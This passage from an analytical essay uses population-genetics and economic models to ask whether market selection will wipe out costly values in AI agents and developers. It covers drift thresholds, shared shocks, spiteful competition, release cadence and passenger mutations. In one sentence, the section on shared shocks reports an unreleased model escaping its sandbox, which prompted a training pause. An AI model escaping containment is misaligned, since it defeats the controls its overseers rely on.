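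The last row describes a hypothetical economy of a million agents that each have their own values, earn money and spend it on copying themselves. The Darwinian argument that any cost is fatal fits this economy far better than it fits today's market. A scruple that cost an agent one part in 10,000 per round would be a hundred times the threshold. The hardware for such a population would not have to come from the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half.

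A million agents could still have a small effective number, *N*_e. If the variance in how many copies they leave is 1,000, because a few agents make nearly all the money, *N*_e is about 1,000 and the threshold rises to 0.1%. Changes of base model could reduce *N*_e even more. Suppose a round lasts a month and once a year every agent moves to one of five new base models, from which it takes its values. The harmonic mean of eleven rounds at a million and one at five is about 60, so the threshold is 1.7% a month. If the agents instead carry their values from model to model in notes or instructions, there is no such bottleneck and the threshold stays at one in a million.

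### How a firm can gain by harming its rivals

Competition can be intense even when there are few competitors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. When there are few firms, each can also directly affect the others' profits, an effect that the formulas for random drift leave out.

The economist Mark Schaffer used this fact in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) against Milton Friedman's conjecture that the firms that survive are, in effect, those that maximise profit. He showed that the conjecture can fail when firms have market power. A firm may do something that lowers its own profit but harms its rivals more, which Schaffer calls spiteful behaviour. The firm is then less likely to survive than if it had maximised profit, but still more likely to survive than its rivals.

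Suppose two firms sell the same service at a price of $100 minus $1 for each unit they sell in total, and each unit costs $10 to provide. If both sell 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900. Neither can earn more by changing its own output alone. Now suppose one firm sells 40 units instead. The price falls to $30, so that firm earns $800 and its rival earns $600. It has given up $100 to cost its rival $300, which improves its position if investors abandon the less profitable firm.

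Harming a single rival helps a firm most when it has few other rivals. If an attack lowers the attacker's growth by 1% and the victim's by 5%, the attacker comes out about 4% ahead in a market of two. Among 101 equal firms, the average rival loses only 0.05%, so the attacker falls about 0.95% behind the average rival. The other 99 firms benefit from the victim's loss without losing any growth themselves.

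This effect usually works against value overhead. Schaffer's result means we can't presume that every departure from profit maximisation is a handicap, but it favours departures that harm rivals, and most scruples help them. For example, a firm that turns away a dishonest customer sends that customer to a competitor. If the refusal lowers the firm's growth by 1% and its only rival gains the same amount, the gap between them is about 2%. If a hundred rivals share the gain, the gap is about 1.01%. Having few competitors can therefore double the disadvantage a cost creates, while also raising the threshold for eliminating it.

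Some values hurt rivals more than they hurt the firm that holds them. A developer that gives its models away on principle may lose some sales but reduce a competitor's sales by far more. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell by 84% between early January and late November 2026, while open-weight models' share of tokens rose from under a third to more than three quarters. Part of the price drop occurred because customers switched to cheaper models, so it does not measure how much the sellers of closed models lost.

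Doubling the cost of an ordinary scruple from 1% to 2% still leaves it below the 6% threshold estimated from one year of business spending. Selection is more likely to eliminate a scruple against attacking rivals. In the two-firm example, the firm that refuses to flood the market earns 25% less than the one that floods it. If each firm's size next year were proportional to its profit this year, the scruple's cost would be 25%, enough for selection to act on even with an effective population of sixteen.

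## Shocks that hit every copy of a design at once

In an economy of a million separately varying agents, the drift threshold is one part in a million if each agent's luck is independent. But agents that run on the same model also share some luck. If a court orders the developer to withdraw the model because of how it was trained, they all lose their business on the same day. A *shared shock* is good or bad luck that hits every copy of a design at once, so adding copies does not average it out.

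Suppose a design has a million copies, and each copy's earnings typically vary by 10% from one round to the next. If the copies have independent luck, most of the good and bad results cancel, and total earnings vary by only 0.01%. This is because the sum of *n* independent fluctuations grows with the square root of *n*, while total earnings grow with *n*. If all the copies do well or badly together, the combined fluctuation also grows with *n*, and the total varies by the full 10%. Even a 1% correlation between copies makes the total vary by 1%, as much as it would with only 100 independent copies.

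Outages are the most familiar shared shocks in AI. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down one morning in September 2026. Outages are common but rarely hit all three at once (Walker 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). An outage at one service gives its users a reason to try a rival, but if all three are down for equally long, none gains an advantage over the others.

A failed training run would hurt every copy of the next model before any of them existed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports a milder setback in August 2026, when OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) says the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. If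 a developer that doubles in size every year loses two weeks of growth, it ends the year 2.6% smaller than it would have been. A value with a cost of 1% a year would take more than two and a half years to do as much damage. But such a halt counts as luck only for values that had no part in causing it, and a value that made escapes less likely would have brought a benefit.

Shared shocks change market shares only if they affect competitors differently, but a slight difference is enough. Ascensao, Lok and Hallatschek (2024), in *Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations*, mixed two closely related strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, split each mixture into sixteen cultures and let them grow for a day under the same conditions. The variance in the rarer strain's share grew with the square of that share, as expected if shocks hit a whole strain at once.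 If chance had affected each cell independently, the variance would have been proportional to the share. The two strains' numbers rose and fell together with a correlation of over 90%, but the small differences between their fluctuations still moved the shares far more than random drift could. Another pair, an ancestral strain and a mutant of it, showed only random drift.

### Danino and Shnerb's model

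The physicists Matan Danino and Nadav Shnerb calculated how such shocks affect a variant's chance of taking over. In the model of Danino and Shnerb (2017), in *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment*, two randomly chosen members of a population of *N* compete at each step. The loser dies and the winner leaves a copy. A round consists of *N* such contests. The variant has an average advantage *s*₀, which is negative if it carries a cost, so a cost of 0.1% means that *s*₀ is −0.001. Changing conditions add γ to this advantage or subtract γ from it, and switch between the two after δ rounds on average. The strength of the noise is *g* = γ²δ/2. Longer swings count for more because their effects build up before conditions reverse. If *Ng* is much larger than 1, a variant that starts with a single member has this chance of taking over:

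probability of fixation = (1 − (1 + *g*)^(−*s*₀/*g*)) / (1 − (*Ng*)^(−2*s*₀/*g*))

With a cost of 0.1%, swings of 10% that last one round, and a million members, *g* is 0.005, *Ng* is 5,000 and *s*₀/*g* is −0.2. The numerator is about −0.001 and the denominator is 1 − 5,000^0.4, or about −29, so the chance of fixation is about 3.4 × 10^−5. Under the same swings, a variant with no cost has a chance of ln(1 + *g*)/(2 ln *Ng*), or about 2.9 × 10^−4, so the cost reduces the chance to roughly a ninth. Without the swings, the costly variant's chance would be about 10^−437.

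In this example, a population ten times larger reduces the costly variant's chance of fixation only by a factor of about 2.5. The chance falls as a power of *N*, whereas under random drift alone it falls exponentially. Meyer and Shnerb explain the difference in *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment* (2018). When the swings are larger than the cost, the costly variant outgrows its rival in good rounds, here by 9.9%, and a lucky series of good rounds can carry it to fixation. When the cost is larger than the swings, the variant is at a disadvantage even in the best conditions, so it can take over only by winning an improbable number of individual contests, and its chance again falls exponentially with *N*. *Progress and open problems in evolutionary dynamics* (2018) reviews other theoretical work in which fluctuating environments make harmful mutations more likely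 to become fixed.

The table gives the rate of fixation relative to a variant with no cost, in a population of a million with swings that last one round.

| Cost per round | No swings | Swings of 10% | Swings of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.58 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |
| 0.01% | practically none | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | practically none | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| 1% | practically none | practically none | 0.04 |

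For small *g*, these rates follow the same curve as those for random drift, with 2*s* ln(*Ng*)/*g* in place of 2*Ns*. The threshold is therefore a cost of about *g*/ln(*Ng*), which matches the threshold Ascensao and colleagues derive from their own model. With swings of 10%, it is about 0.06%, nearly 600 times the drift threshold of one part in a million. With swings of 30%, it is about 0.4%. Population size matters much less than under drift alone, because it enters only through a logarithm. Increasing the population from a million to a billion lowers the drift threshold a thousandfold, but lowers the threshold with 10% swings only from 0.06% to 0.03%.

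A costly value is more likely to take over if it is already common. If it and its lean rival each start with half of the million, then in the same model the costly value has a 15% chance of taking over with swings of 10%, compared with about 10^−217 without swings.

All these figures assume that the swings affect members with the value differently from members without it. That would be true if one developer trained the value into all its models and a rival trained it into none. But if agents with and without the value run on the same model, an outage hits both groups equally and doesn't protect the value from selection. The same is largely true if the value is equally common on a hundred different models. So shared shocks protect a value more when it belongs to a whole design than when operators add it to individual agents.

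The formula does not apply to today's few leading developers, because *Ng* would be below 1. The estimate that the effective number of competitors for business customers is 16 came from actual changes in market share, so it already includes shocks to a developer's whole business.

### How long two firms must compete

A simpler calculation works for a single pair of firms. Suppose one firm has a cost of *s* a year, and luck makes the two firms' relative growth vary by σ, the standard deviation. If each year's luck is independent, the logarithm of the odds between them falls by about *st* on average after *t* years, while luck typically moves it up or down by σ√*t*. The cost is small at first but grows faster than the luck. It exceeds luck by two standard deviations once *st* is greater than 2σ√*t*, which happens after

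*t* = (2σ/*s*)² years

If σ is 30%, that takes 3,600 years for a cost of 1% and 36 years for a cost of 10%. If two firms start out equal and differ by a cost of 1%, the costly one has about a 46% chance of being the larger after ten years and a 37% chance after a hundred. Because the time is inversely proportional to the square of *s*, frequent rounds shorten it greatly. A cost of 1% per monthly release is about 12% a year, which reduces the time to 25 years.

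The wait is also much shorter for a large group of firms. With a hundred costly firms and a hundred lean ones, all with independent luck, the average costly firm would fall two standard deviations behind the average lean one after 36 years, even at a cost of 1%. If all the costly firms share their luck because they use the same model, the wait rises to about 1,800 years. If the lean firms also share theirs because they all use a different model, the wait is 3,600 years again.

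### How much firms' growth varies

A σ of 30% is about right for two large, established companies. Moran, Secchi and Bouchaud (2024), in *Revisiting Granular Models of Firm Growth*, measured how far the annual sales growth of 24,233 publicly traded American companies strayed from each company's own average between 1961 and 2020. The typical deviation averaged 48%, ranging from 122% in the group of smallest firms to 22% in the group of largest. If two firms have independent luck, their relative growth varies √2 times as much as each firm's own growth, or 31% for two of the largest.

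*Volatility and Dispersion in Business Growth Rates* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2007) found similar figures using employment. In 2001, employment volatility was 26% for publicly traded American firms and 42% for privately held ones. Among private firms, it fell with age, from 45% at six to nine years to 28% at 25 years or more.

| Two firms of this kind | Volatility of each | σ for the pair | Years for a 1% cost | Years for a 10% cost |
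|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest listed firms, sales | 22% | 31% | 3,800 | 38 |
| Listed firms, employment | 26% | 37% | 5,400 | 54 |
| Private firms aged 25 or more, employment | 28% | 40% | 6,300 | 63 |
| Private firms aged 6 to 9, employment | 45% | 64% | 16,000 | 160 |
| Average listed firm, sales | 48% | 68% | 18,000 | 180 |

AI developers are young, and their relative growth probably varies by more than 30% a year. In Menlo Ventures' figures for business spending on models, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew by 20% in one year, while its lead over Google more than tripled.

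On the other hand, the table may overstate how much luck differs between two direct competitors. A recession or a chip shortage hurts both, and the part of the effect they share cancels out of their relative growth. If the luck of two of the largest listed firms had a correlation of 0.5, σ would fall from 31% to 22%, and the wait for a 1% cost would fall from 3,800 years to 1,900.

σ overstates the long-run effect of luck if a firm that pulls ahead one year tends to lose its lead the next, as when rivals copy a successful model, because the gains and losses cancel. It understates the effect if good years tend to follow good years. Extreme years are also more common than they would be under a normal distribution. Moran and colleagues found that sales rose or fell by a factor of more than 150 about once in a thousand observations. A single such year would outweigh a 1% cost accumulated over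 five centuries.

Size protects firms from luck less than it would if they were made up of many equal, independent units. In that case, a firm 100 times larger than another would be a tenth as volatile. In Moran and colleagues' data, volatility falls only by a factor of about 2.5, and by even less among the very largest firms. One possible explanation is that a few units account for most of a large firm's sales, but the models they tested with this assumption did not fit the data well. An AI company that sells one model to all its customers remains volatile for a simpler reason, which is that a bad release affects nearly all its revenue.

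### Why noise does not cancel a constant cost

Luck delays the point at which a cost reliably decides the outcome, but it does not remove the cost. In Danino and Shnerb's example, a good round multiplies the costly variant's odds by about 1.104 and a bad one by about 0.904. One of each leaves 99.8% of the original odds, so the loss is still 0.1% a round. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* explains that if conditions switch fast enough, a mutation's fate depends on this kind of compounded average, called its geometric mean fitness. The costly variant's share therefore still goes to zero over unlimited time in an unlimited population. The calculation assumes that good and bad conditions keep alternating, and a lasting change in which traits are favoured could turn the cost into an advantage.

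Volatility itself also lowers the compounded average. In Ascensao and colleagues' model, if a type's shared shocks have a higher variance than its rival's, its effective advantage falls by half the difference. If a cautious developer's growth varies by 10% a round and a reckless rival's by 15%, the cautious developer gains an advantage of about 0.6% a round. Selection would still favour caution if it reduced average growth by less than this.

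Meyer and Shnerb found that fluctuations can preserve a costly type for a very long time if members compete in a certain way. In a forest, for example, trees die for reasons unrelated to their type, and seeds from the whole forest compete for each gap. A rare type whose seeds are doing well can take gaps from almost everyone, while a common type in the same position competes mostly with itself. With swings of 10%, a very rare type wins about 1.105 times its usual share of the gaps in good conditions and 0.905 times in bad ones. The average is 1.005, so rarity gives it an advantage of about 0.5% a round, which outweighs a cost of 0.1%. The costly type then fluctuates around 40% of the population. For a million members and swings that last one round, Meyer and Shnerb's scaling rule suggests that it survives for roughly 60,000 rounds. Fluctuations no longer protect the type if its cost exceeds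 half the square of the swings, which is 0.5% here.

A market could work like the forest if most customers stay with their current developer and all developers compete for each new customer. If customers instead switch through direct contests between two developers, as in Danino and Shnerb's model, being rare brings no such advantage. Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, describe a related effect in populations that alternate between conditions that favour rare types and conditions that favour common ones. A new type can spread while rare types are favoured and take over once common types are favoured, so its chance of fixation can be higher than if either set of conditions were permanent.

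## Whether there are enough rounds before conditions change

Even if luck played no part, a small cost would need many rounds to eliminate a value. Suppose that agents with the value and their lean rivals each start with half of the market. For the value's share to fall to 1%, its odds must shrink from 1 to 1/99. Each round multiplies the odds by (1 − *s*), which is close to e^(−*s*) for small costs, so the *replacement time* is

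*t* = ln(99)/*s* ≈ 4.6/*s*

A fall in share from 50% to 1% takes about 460 rounds at a cost of 1% and 4,600 at a cost of 0.1%. The starting and finishing shares matter less than the cost because the number of rounds depends on them only logarithmically. A fall from 99% to 1% takes twice as long as one from 50% to 1%, and a fall from 50% to one in a million takes three times as long.

### From rounds to years

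If firms gain or lose share once a year, when they set their budgets, a 1% cost takes 460 years to do this. AI developers have shorter rounds. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto counted the flagship text and reasoning models of seven developers and found 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, a new flagship appeared about every eight days, and the average developer released one about every eight weeks. Eight weeks is the better estimate of a round, because a round should be long enough for each competitor to release a new model.

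Other figures suggest a similar length. The newsletter writer prosperinai, in *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?*, lists new versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus in February, April and May 2026. The forecasting company FutureSearch puts the industry's release cadence at two to six weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what language models can do, for about a year. After February 2024, however, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

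Developers can also run rounds without releasing anything. In an automated design search, a program makes variants of a design, tests them and builds the next versions from the best ones. If each test takes a minute, the search can complete 4,600 rounds in just over three days.

| Length of a round | Replacement time at a 1% cost | At a 0.1% cost |
|---|---|---|
| One year (annual budgets) | 460 years | 4,600 years |
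| Eight weeks (one developer's flagship models) | 70 years | 700 years |
| Two weeks (the fast end of FutureSearch's range) | 18 years | 180 years |
| One hour (a slow automated search) | 19 days | 6 months |
| One minute (a fast automated search) | 8 hours | 3 days |

### The race to colonise space

The longest-running dispute about the number of rounds concerns the distant future. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists spreading outwards from one origin. A seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. No one can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it.

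If colonists at the leading edge could keep up with it and still grow in number, some of them could give up that growth to move faster, by launching their seeds sooner or sending them farther. Their descendants would then become the new leading edge. This continues until colonists at the edge travel at the highest average speed they can sustain without dying out. By then, on average, only one seed from each oasis survives to found another colony. A colony that spends resources on anything other than growth and travel falls behind. Hanson's conclusion requires colonists with varied or changeable values, colonies free to act on those values, and a wave that has lasted long enough for selection to dominate.

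Carl Shulman replied in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined a race between Locusts, who care only about expanding, and Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians wait to produce welfare until they have reached the most distant galaxies, so until then they only have to carry an instruction to do it later. A probe needs vast amounts of astronomical and technical data anyway. The instruction might add one part in a billion to that data, which may itself be a tiny fraction of the probe's mass. Shulman therefore guessed that the Eudaimonians would travel slower by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind, or less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light.

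The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, which ends the race long before this cost matters. *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) puts the limit at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light-years, even for a probe travelling at almost the speed of light. In an endless universe the cost would eventually be decisive. If the two civilisations started 10 light-years apart, the lag would equal that distance after 10 trillion light-years, and after a trillion trillion light-years the Locusts would have surrounded their rivals.

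The number of rounds before that limit depends on how far each probe flies before it stops to build others. Sandberg notes that Hanson's short hops allow many generations of selection, while his own long-range probes allow few. He suggests that stops about 100 million parsecs apart may be reasonable, which would allow 47 rounds. If a value reduces its holders' growth by 1% at each stop, they keep 62% of their original odds. With hops of 100 light-years there would be about 150 million rounds, and even a cost of one part in ten million would reduce their odds to almost zero. A cost of one part in a trillion would have almost no effect in either case. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends more on his guess about the cost than on the limit set by cosmic expansion.

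That calculation assumes that a slightly slower probe loses only a slightly smaller share. If the first arrival takes everything, a tiny lag could decide every race between probes that leave together for the same galaxy. Over a billion light-years, a probe that is slower by one part in a trillion arrives about nine hours later. Shulman expects random events such as meteorite impacts to outweigh such a small difference. The Locusts would win every such race if the probes flew with perfect regularity, but only 50.03% of them if each arrival time typically varied by a year.

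In a comment on the post, Hanson agreed that patient colonists who controlled much of the initial frontier could end up with much of the unburned resources. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis for their own ends only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

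In Carlsmith's example, however, burning a galaxy makes the next trip 1% faster, an advantage ten billion times larger than the one Shulman calculated. Shulman's Eudaimonians would then also burn resources early on, whenever the extra speed gained them more resources than they burned. They would stop as the universe filled and extra speed gained them less. This would preserve their share of the universe but leave less of it to turn into happy lives.

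Another commenter objected that Shulman had assumed there would be no attacks or mutations. Colonists who had to spend everything on defence would have nothing left for happiness, and a mutant probe that dropped the instruction might spread faster. Shulman had already argued in his post that error-correcting codes make mutation far rarer in computers than in animals. He replied to the point about attacks that interstellar distances are large and that threatened colonists could at least use their resources quickly. Sandberg assumes that no one can profitably seize an occupied system, because its owners could destroy the resources before the invader got them.

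Hanson's later work narrows the disagreement. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), he gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants a million years from now. He also writes that colonists can stay competitive for a long time even if they occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources to oases far behind the frontier, because selection works against this "only weakly". Those who stay behind can develop the oases and defend them with few resources, though long-distance weapons might still destroy them. Long after the frontier has passed, a region's character therefore depends on what its first colonists happened to leave there. So Hanson, too, allows that values that don't help colonists stay at the frontier could shape most of the settled universe, provided that acting on them takes very few resources away from staying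 there.

### When selection changes direction

On Earth, a change in what succeeds is more likely to interrupt a contest. A value with a 1% cost that starts with half of the market has 12% after 200 rounds. If conditions then reverse and the value brings a 1% advantage, it regains its original share in another 200 rounds. A reversal comes too late if no one still holds the value. In a population of 1,000, only one member would still hold it after about 690 rounds at a 1% cost, or about 135 rounds at a 5% cost.

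Selection can eliminate even a value that is worth having on average if the benefit comes too late. For example, a precaution might lower its holders' odds by 10% in each of 95 rounds, then protect them in five rounds of disaster that each destroy 90% of the businesses without it. Over all hundred rounds, the precaution multiplies its holders' odds by about 4.5. But in a population of 1,000, the last holder would be gone after about 66 rounds, before the first disaster.

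*Fate of a mutation in a fluctuating environment* (Cvijovic, Good and colleagues, 2015) also found that populations may have difficulty maintaining specialised traits even when losing them lowers average success. Over a wide range of conditions, selection could not distinguish mutations that were substantially beneficial on average from substantially harmful ones. A mutation that helped in one environment and did more harm in another could even be more likely to take over than one that was always beneficial.

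A variant's fate depends on its average effect only when conditions change fast enough for good and bad periods to cancel out. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* also covers slower changes. If conditions last longer than a variant takes to replace its rivals, its fate depends only on the conditions at the time. At intermediate rates of change, a variant can gain or lose a large share in one period but must also survive the next.

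In this middle case, timing can matter more than the average benefit. In the paper's simulations of large populations, where many beneficial mutations competed at once, mutations whose effect varied strongly with the environment were sometimes 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as steady ones with the same average benefit. A lineage that arises at the start of a good period grows quickly, so it produces more of the later beneficial mutations, which help it survive when conditions turn. Under the paper's approximation, a mutation whose effect swings 10 percentage points above and below its average, with each phase lasting 100 generations, is about 15 times as likely to take over as a steady one. A costly value could benefit in the same way if a developer gave it to a model just as customers began to want it, and then built many later models on that one after it succeeded.

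A yeast experiment gives some support to the weaker claim that change slows adaptation. Song and colleagues (*Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution*, 2025) let populations evolve for 800 generations and found fewer beneficial mutations in changing conditions than in constant ones. One reviewer pointed out that the accompanying simulations set the time between changes close to 1/*s*. Beneficial mutations would take over if conditions changed more slowly and would barely spread if they changed faster. Another reviewer objected that sequencing a single clone cannot show that its mutations are fixed in the population.

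Bell (2010), in *Fluctuating selection*, argues that environments vary on every timescale, so conditions differ more as more time passes. Small costs take the longest to eliminate a value, so they are the most exposed to reversals. A cost of 10% a year needs about 44 years of roughly constant conditions, while a cost of 0.1% a year needs about 4,600.

### How many values selection can remove at once

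A complex set of values may have hundreds of parts, and selection may not be able to remove them all in the time it takes to remove one. The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane raised this problem for genes in 1957, when he calculated how many deaths it takes for selection to replace one variant with another.

The simplest version of his argument concerns organisms with one copy of each gene. If a share *q* of the population still has the costly variant, selection removes about *sq* of the population in that round. Adding this up over all the rounds until the lean variant has taken over gives

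total selective deaths ≈ ln(1/*p*₀) × population size

where *p*₀ is the lean variant's starting share. The cost *s* has dropped out, because a smaller cost kills fewer members per round for proportionately more rounds. If the lean variant starts as one member in 1,000, the total is 6.9 times the population. For organisms with two copies of each gene, Haldane took about 30 times the population as a typical figure. If selection can cause a tenth of the population to die in each generation without endangering the species, one replacement takes 300 generations.

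The simple version would protect complexity if it applied to values. Suppose that 1,000 separate values each have a lean alternative, which one in 1,000 competitors has at the start, and that selection can remove 10% of competitors per round. Replacing one value would take all the failures from 69 rounds, so replacing all 1,000 would take 69,000 rounds, however large the individual costs.

Kimura based his 1968 theory of neutral evolution on Haldane's limit, arguing that DNA had changed too fast for selection to have driven every replacement. In the same year, John Maynard Smith and John Sved objected to the way Haldane counted the deaths that selection requires. Individuals compete as wholes, so one death can remove many harmful variants together. Many organisms die in every generation from lack of food or space, and selection can influence which ones die without increasing the total number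 of deaths.

Suppose that in an idealised market, each of a thousand values is present in half of the competitors, independently of the others, and costs 0.01%. If each round eliminates the tenth of competitors with the most of these values, and newcomers combine values from several survivors, the average number of these values per competitor falls by about three in the first round. Each value would be present in only 1% of competitors after about 220 rounds, compared with 6,800 by Haldane's method of counting.

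But real markets don't rank firms by their value overhead alone. In this example, competitors differ in total cost by only about 0.16%. If luck makes their growth vary by 30%, the worst-performing tenth are mostly unlucky firms, and the average loss in the first round falls from three values to about one sixtieth of a value. Haldane's limit also gives no protection against a rival that lacks all thousand values at once, because its success would be a single replacement.

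### Whether faster AI development strengthens selection

More frequent AI releases speed up replacement only if the loss per release stays the same. Suppose a scruple reduces a developer's growth by 1% a year. If the developer moves from annual releases to one every eight weeks, the loss per release falls to about 0.15%, so replacement takes more releases but still 460 years. Replacement does come sooner if each release carries the full 1% loss, for example because customers compare all the models afresh each time and a fixed fraction of them leave.

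The conditions that make the value costly also have to last. About eighteen months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through a problem at length before answering. According to the research company SemiAnalysis, this shifted the choice of benchmarks from grade-school mathematics to competition problems. Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index then advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. Eighteen months contain about ten rounds of eight weeks. For a value to fall from half of the market to 1% in ten rounds, its cost would have to be 37% per release.

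Releasing models twice as often doesn't give selection more rounds to act if conditions also change twice as often. This is plausible for values whose disadvantage depends on how models are currently built. For example, the time an AI spends checking a plan against its principles is a clear disadvantage when customers expect an instant answer, but it may matter little once they are used to waiting for models to reason.

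Other costs may persist through many such changes. For example, refusing to deceive customers could lose sales no matter how the model was produced. With a release every eight weeks, a cost of 1% per release would reduce that value's share of the market from 50% to about 21% over twenty years. A cost of 3.5% would reduce it to 1%.

Automated searches come closest to combining fast selection with constant conditions, because the developer can keep the same test for as long as the search runs. A search with one round an hour completes about 13,000 rounds in eighteen months. Without noise, that is enough to reduce the share of designs with a particular value from half to 1%, even if the value lowers those designs' growth in the search by only 0.035% a round.

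## Small costs carried along by large improvements

A costly value can also spread if it comes with a larger advantage. A bacterium copies its whole genome when it divides, so a mutation that slightly slows growth will multiply if the same cell has another mutation that greatly speeds growth. Biologists call this *hitchhiking*, and they call the helpful mutation the driver and the harmful one the passenger. In sexual reproduction, recombination mixes the two parents' genes, so some offspring inherit the driver without the passenger.

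Operators copy an AI model's weights whole, so when they copy a model for its coding skill, they also copy its scruples. Suppose better coding raises a model's growth by 20% a round and one of its scruples lowers it by 1%. The model still gains almost 19% a round on its older rivals, and the scruple spreads with it. The 1% reduction would put the model at a disadvantage only against a rival with the same coding skill but without the scruple, and someone would have to build that rival first.

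### How large a cost can hitchhike

In a population that copies whole genomes, everyone alive at some distant date will descend from a single member of today's population. Good and Desai call the time it takes to settle which member *T*_c. By then the ancestor's line is very unlikely to die out, though it may not have taken over yet. Within that line, selection still removes a harmful mutation with cost *s* in about 1/*s* generations. The mutation has to last for *T*_c generations to spread with the line, so the largest cost that can easily spread is about 1/*T*_c.

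Without drivers, chance picks the ancestor, *T*_c is proportional to *N*, and the limit is the drift threshold. Drivers shorten *T*_c. If they are rare enough to take over one at a time, *T*_c is the average wait for the next successful one. If each member produces a driver with probability *U* per generation and each driver raises growth by *b*, the rule for new lean variants gives about 2*NUb* successful drivers per generation, so

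largest cost that easily spreads ≈ 1/*T*_c ≈ 2*NUb*

This limit rises with population size, whereas the drift threshold falls. If a 1% driver arises once in a billion births, a successful one appears every 50,000 generations in a population of a million. The limit is then a cost of 0.002%, twenty times the drift threshold. In a population of three million, the wait is about 17,000 generations and the limit is 0.006%, while the drift threshold is a third of what it was. Below about 200,000 members, drivers are too rare to matter, and the largest cost that can persist shrinks as the population grows, as it does under drift alone.

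The rate of fixation also falls off more gradually than under drift. Relative to a mutation that costs nothing, Good and Desai's approximation for a passenger is

relative rate of fixation ≈ (1 − (*s*/*b*)²) / (1 + *sT*_c)

as long as *s* is smaller than *b*. A passenger that costs as much as its driver gains cannot spread. The table applies the formula to a million separately varying agents, in which a 20% improvement takes over every 1,000 rounds.

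| Cost per round | Random drift alone | With a 20% improvement every 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.31 | 0.999 |
| 0.01% | practically none | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | practically none | 0.50 |
| 1% | practically none | 0.09 |
| 10% | practically none | 0.007 |

In still larger populations, several drivers spread at the same time and compete, and a line usually needs more than one of them to win. *T*_c is then about (1/*b*) ln(*b*/*U*), which hardly depends on *N*. If the population has ten million members and a driver with a 1% advantage arises once in 100,000 births, *T*_c is about 690 generations. The limit is then a cost of 0.14%, roughly 14,000 times the drift threshold.

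These results hold only when individual drivers are strong. If a population adapts through many tiny improvements, Good and Desai find that the limit falls slightly as the population grows. A fast-adapting population can collect more harmful passengers in total, but they make up a shrinking share of fixed mutations because drivers accumulate even faster.

In *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2011) simulated populations of 10,000. Harmful mutations made little difference when beneficial ones were rare, but many spread alongside beneficial ones when those were common. New harmful mutations reduced fitness by 10% on average in these runs, but those that spread this way usually reduced it by less than 1%. Moderately harmful mutations slowed adaptation the most, because selection quickly removed the very harmful ones and the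 slightly harmful ones did little damage. In one set of runs, where harmful mutations arose 5,000 times as often as beneficial ones and the typical mutation of either kind changed fitness by 2%, average fitness slowly declined.

### Passengers in yeast

Passenger mutations, which spread because they occur in the same genomes as useful ones, are easy to find in the laboratory. *Improved use of a public good selects for the evolution of undifferentiated multicellularity* describes yeast that evolved to grow on very little sugar, using a strain that acquires about one new mutation per cell cycle. Twelve evolved clones had 1,521 mutations between them, but only 80 appeared to cause the improvement. To identify those 80, the researchers crossed the evolved yeast with its ancestor and selected offspring that grew in the new way. Strongly useful mutations were in almost all of the selected offspring,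 and the others were in about half.

Few hitchhiking mutations do measurable harm. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* (Plavskin, de Biase and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Buskirk and colleagues that measured 116 of them in yeast. About 3% were significantly harmful, only one reduced fitness by more than 1%, and about 80% looked neutral. This seems to conflict with another yeast experiment the paper cites, in which lines that never mated ended up less fit than lines that did, apparently because of harmful hitchhiking mutations.

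Plavskin and colleagues reconcile the two with their own measurements. They tracked tens of thousands of tiny colonies from 70 yeast lines, each of which had accumulated about four known mutations while largely shielded from selection. About 60% of the lines grew at a significantly different rate from their ancestor. From the spread of growth rates, they infer that 7.5% of new mutations slow growth by more than 1% and another 88% slow it by less, usually too little for common growth tests to detect. Twenty passenger mutations that each slow growth by 0.1% would go undetected individually but slow it by 2% together. The estimate is uncertain for the smallest effects, since the data are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 94% of single-letter mutations having no effect.

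The 3% figure therefore fits the theory reasonably well, since under a limit of 1/*T*_c many small costs would escape elimination but few large ones would. Good and Desai also expected the combined burden to be small in laboratory yeast. Harmful mutations would begin to slow adaptation only if they arose about ten times as often as yeast mutations of every kind.

### What separates skills from values in AI

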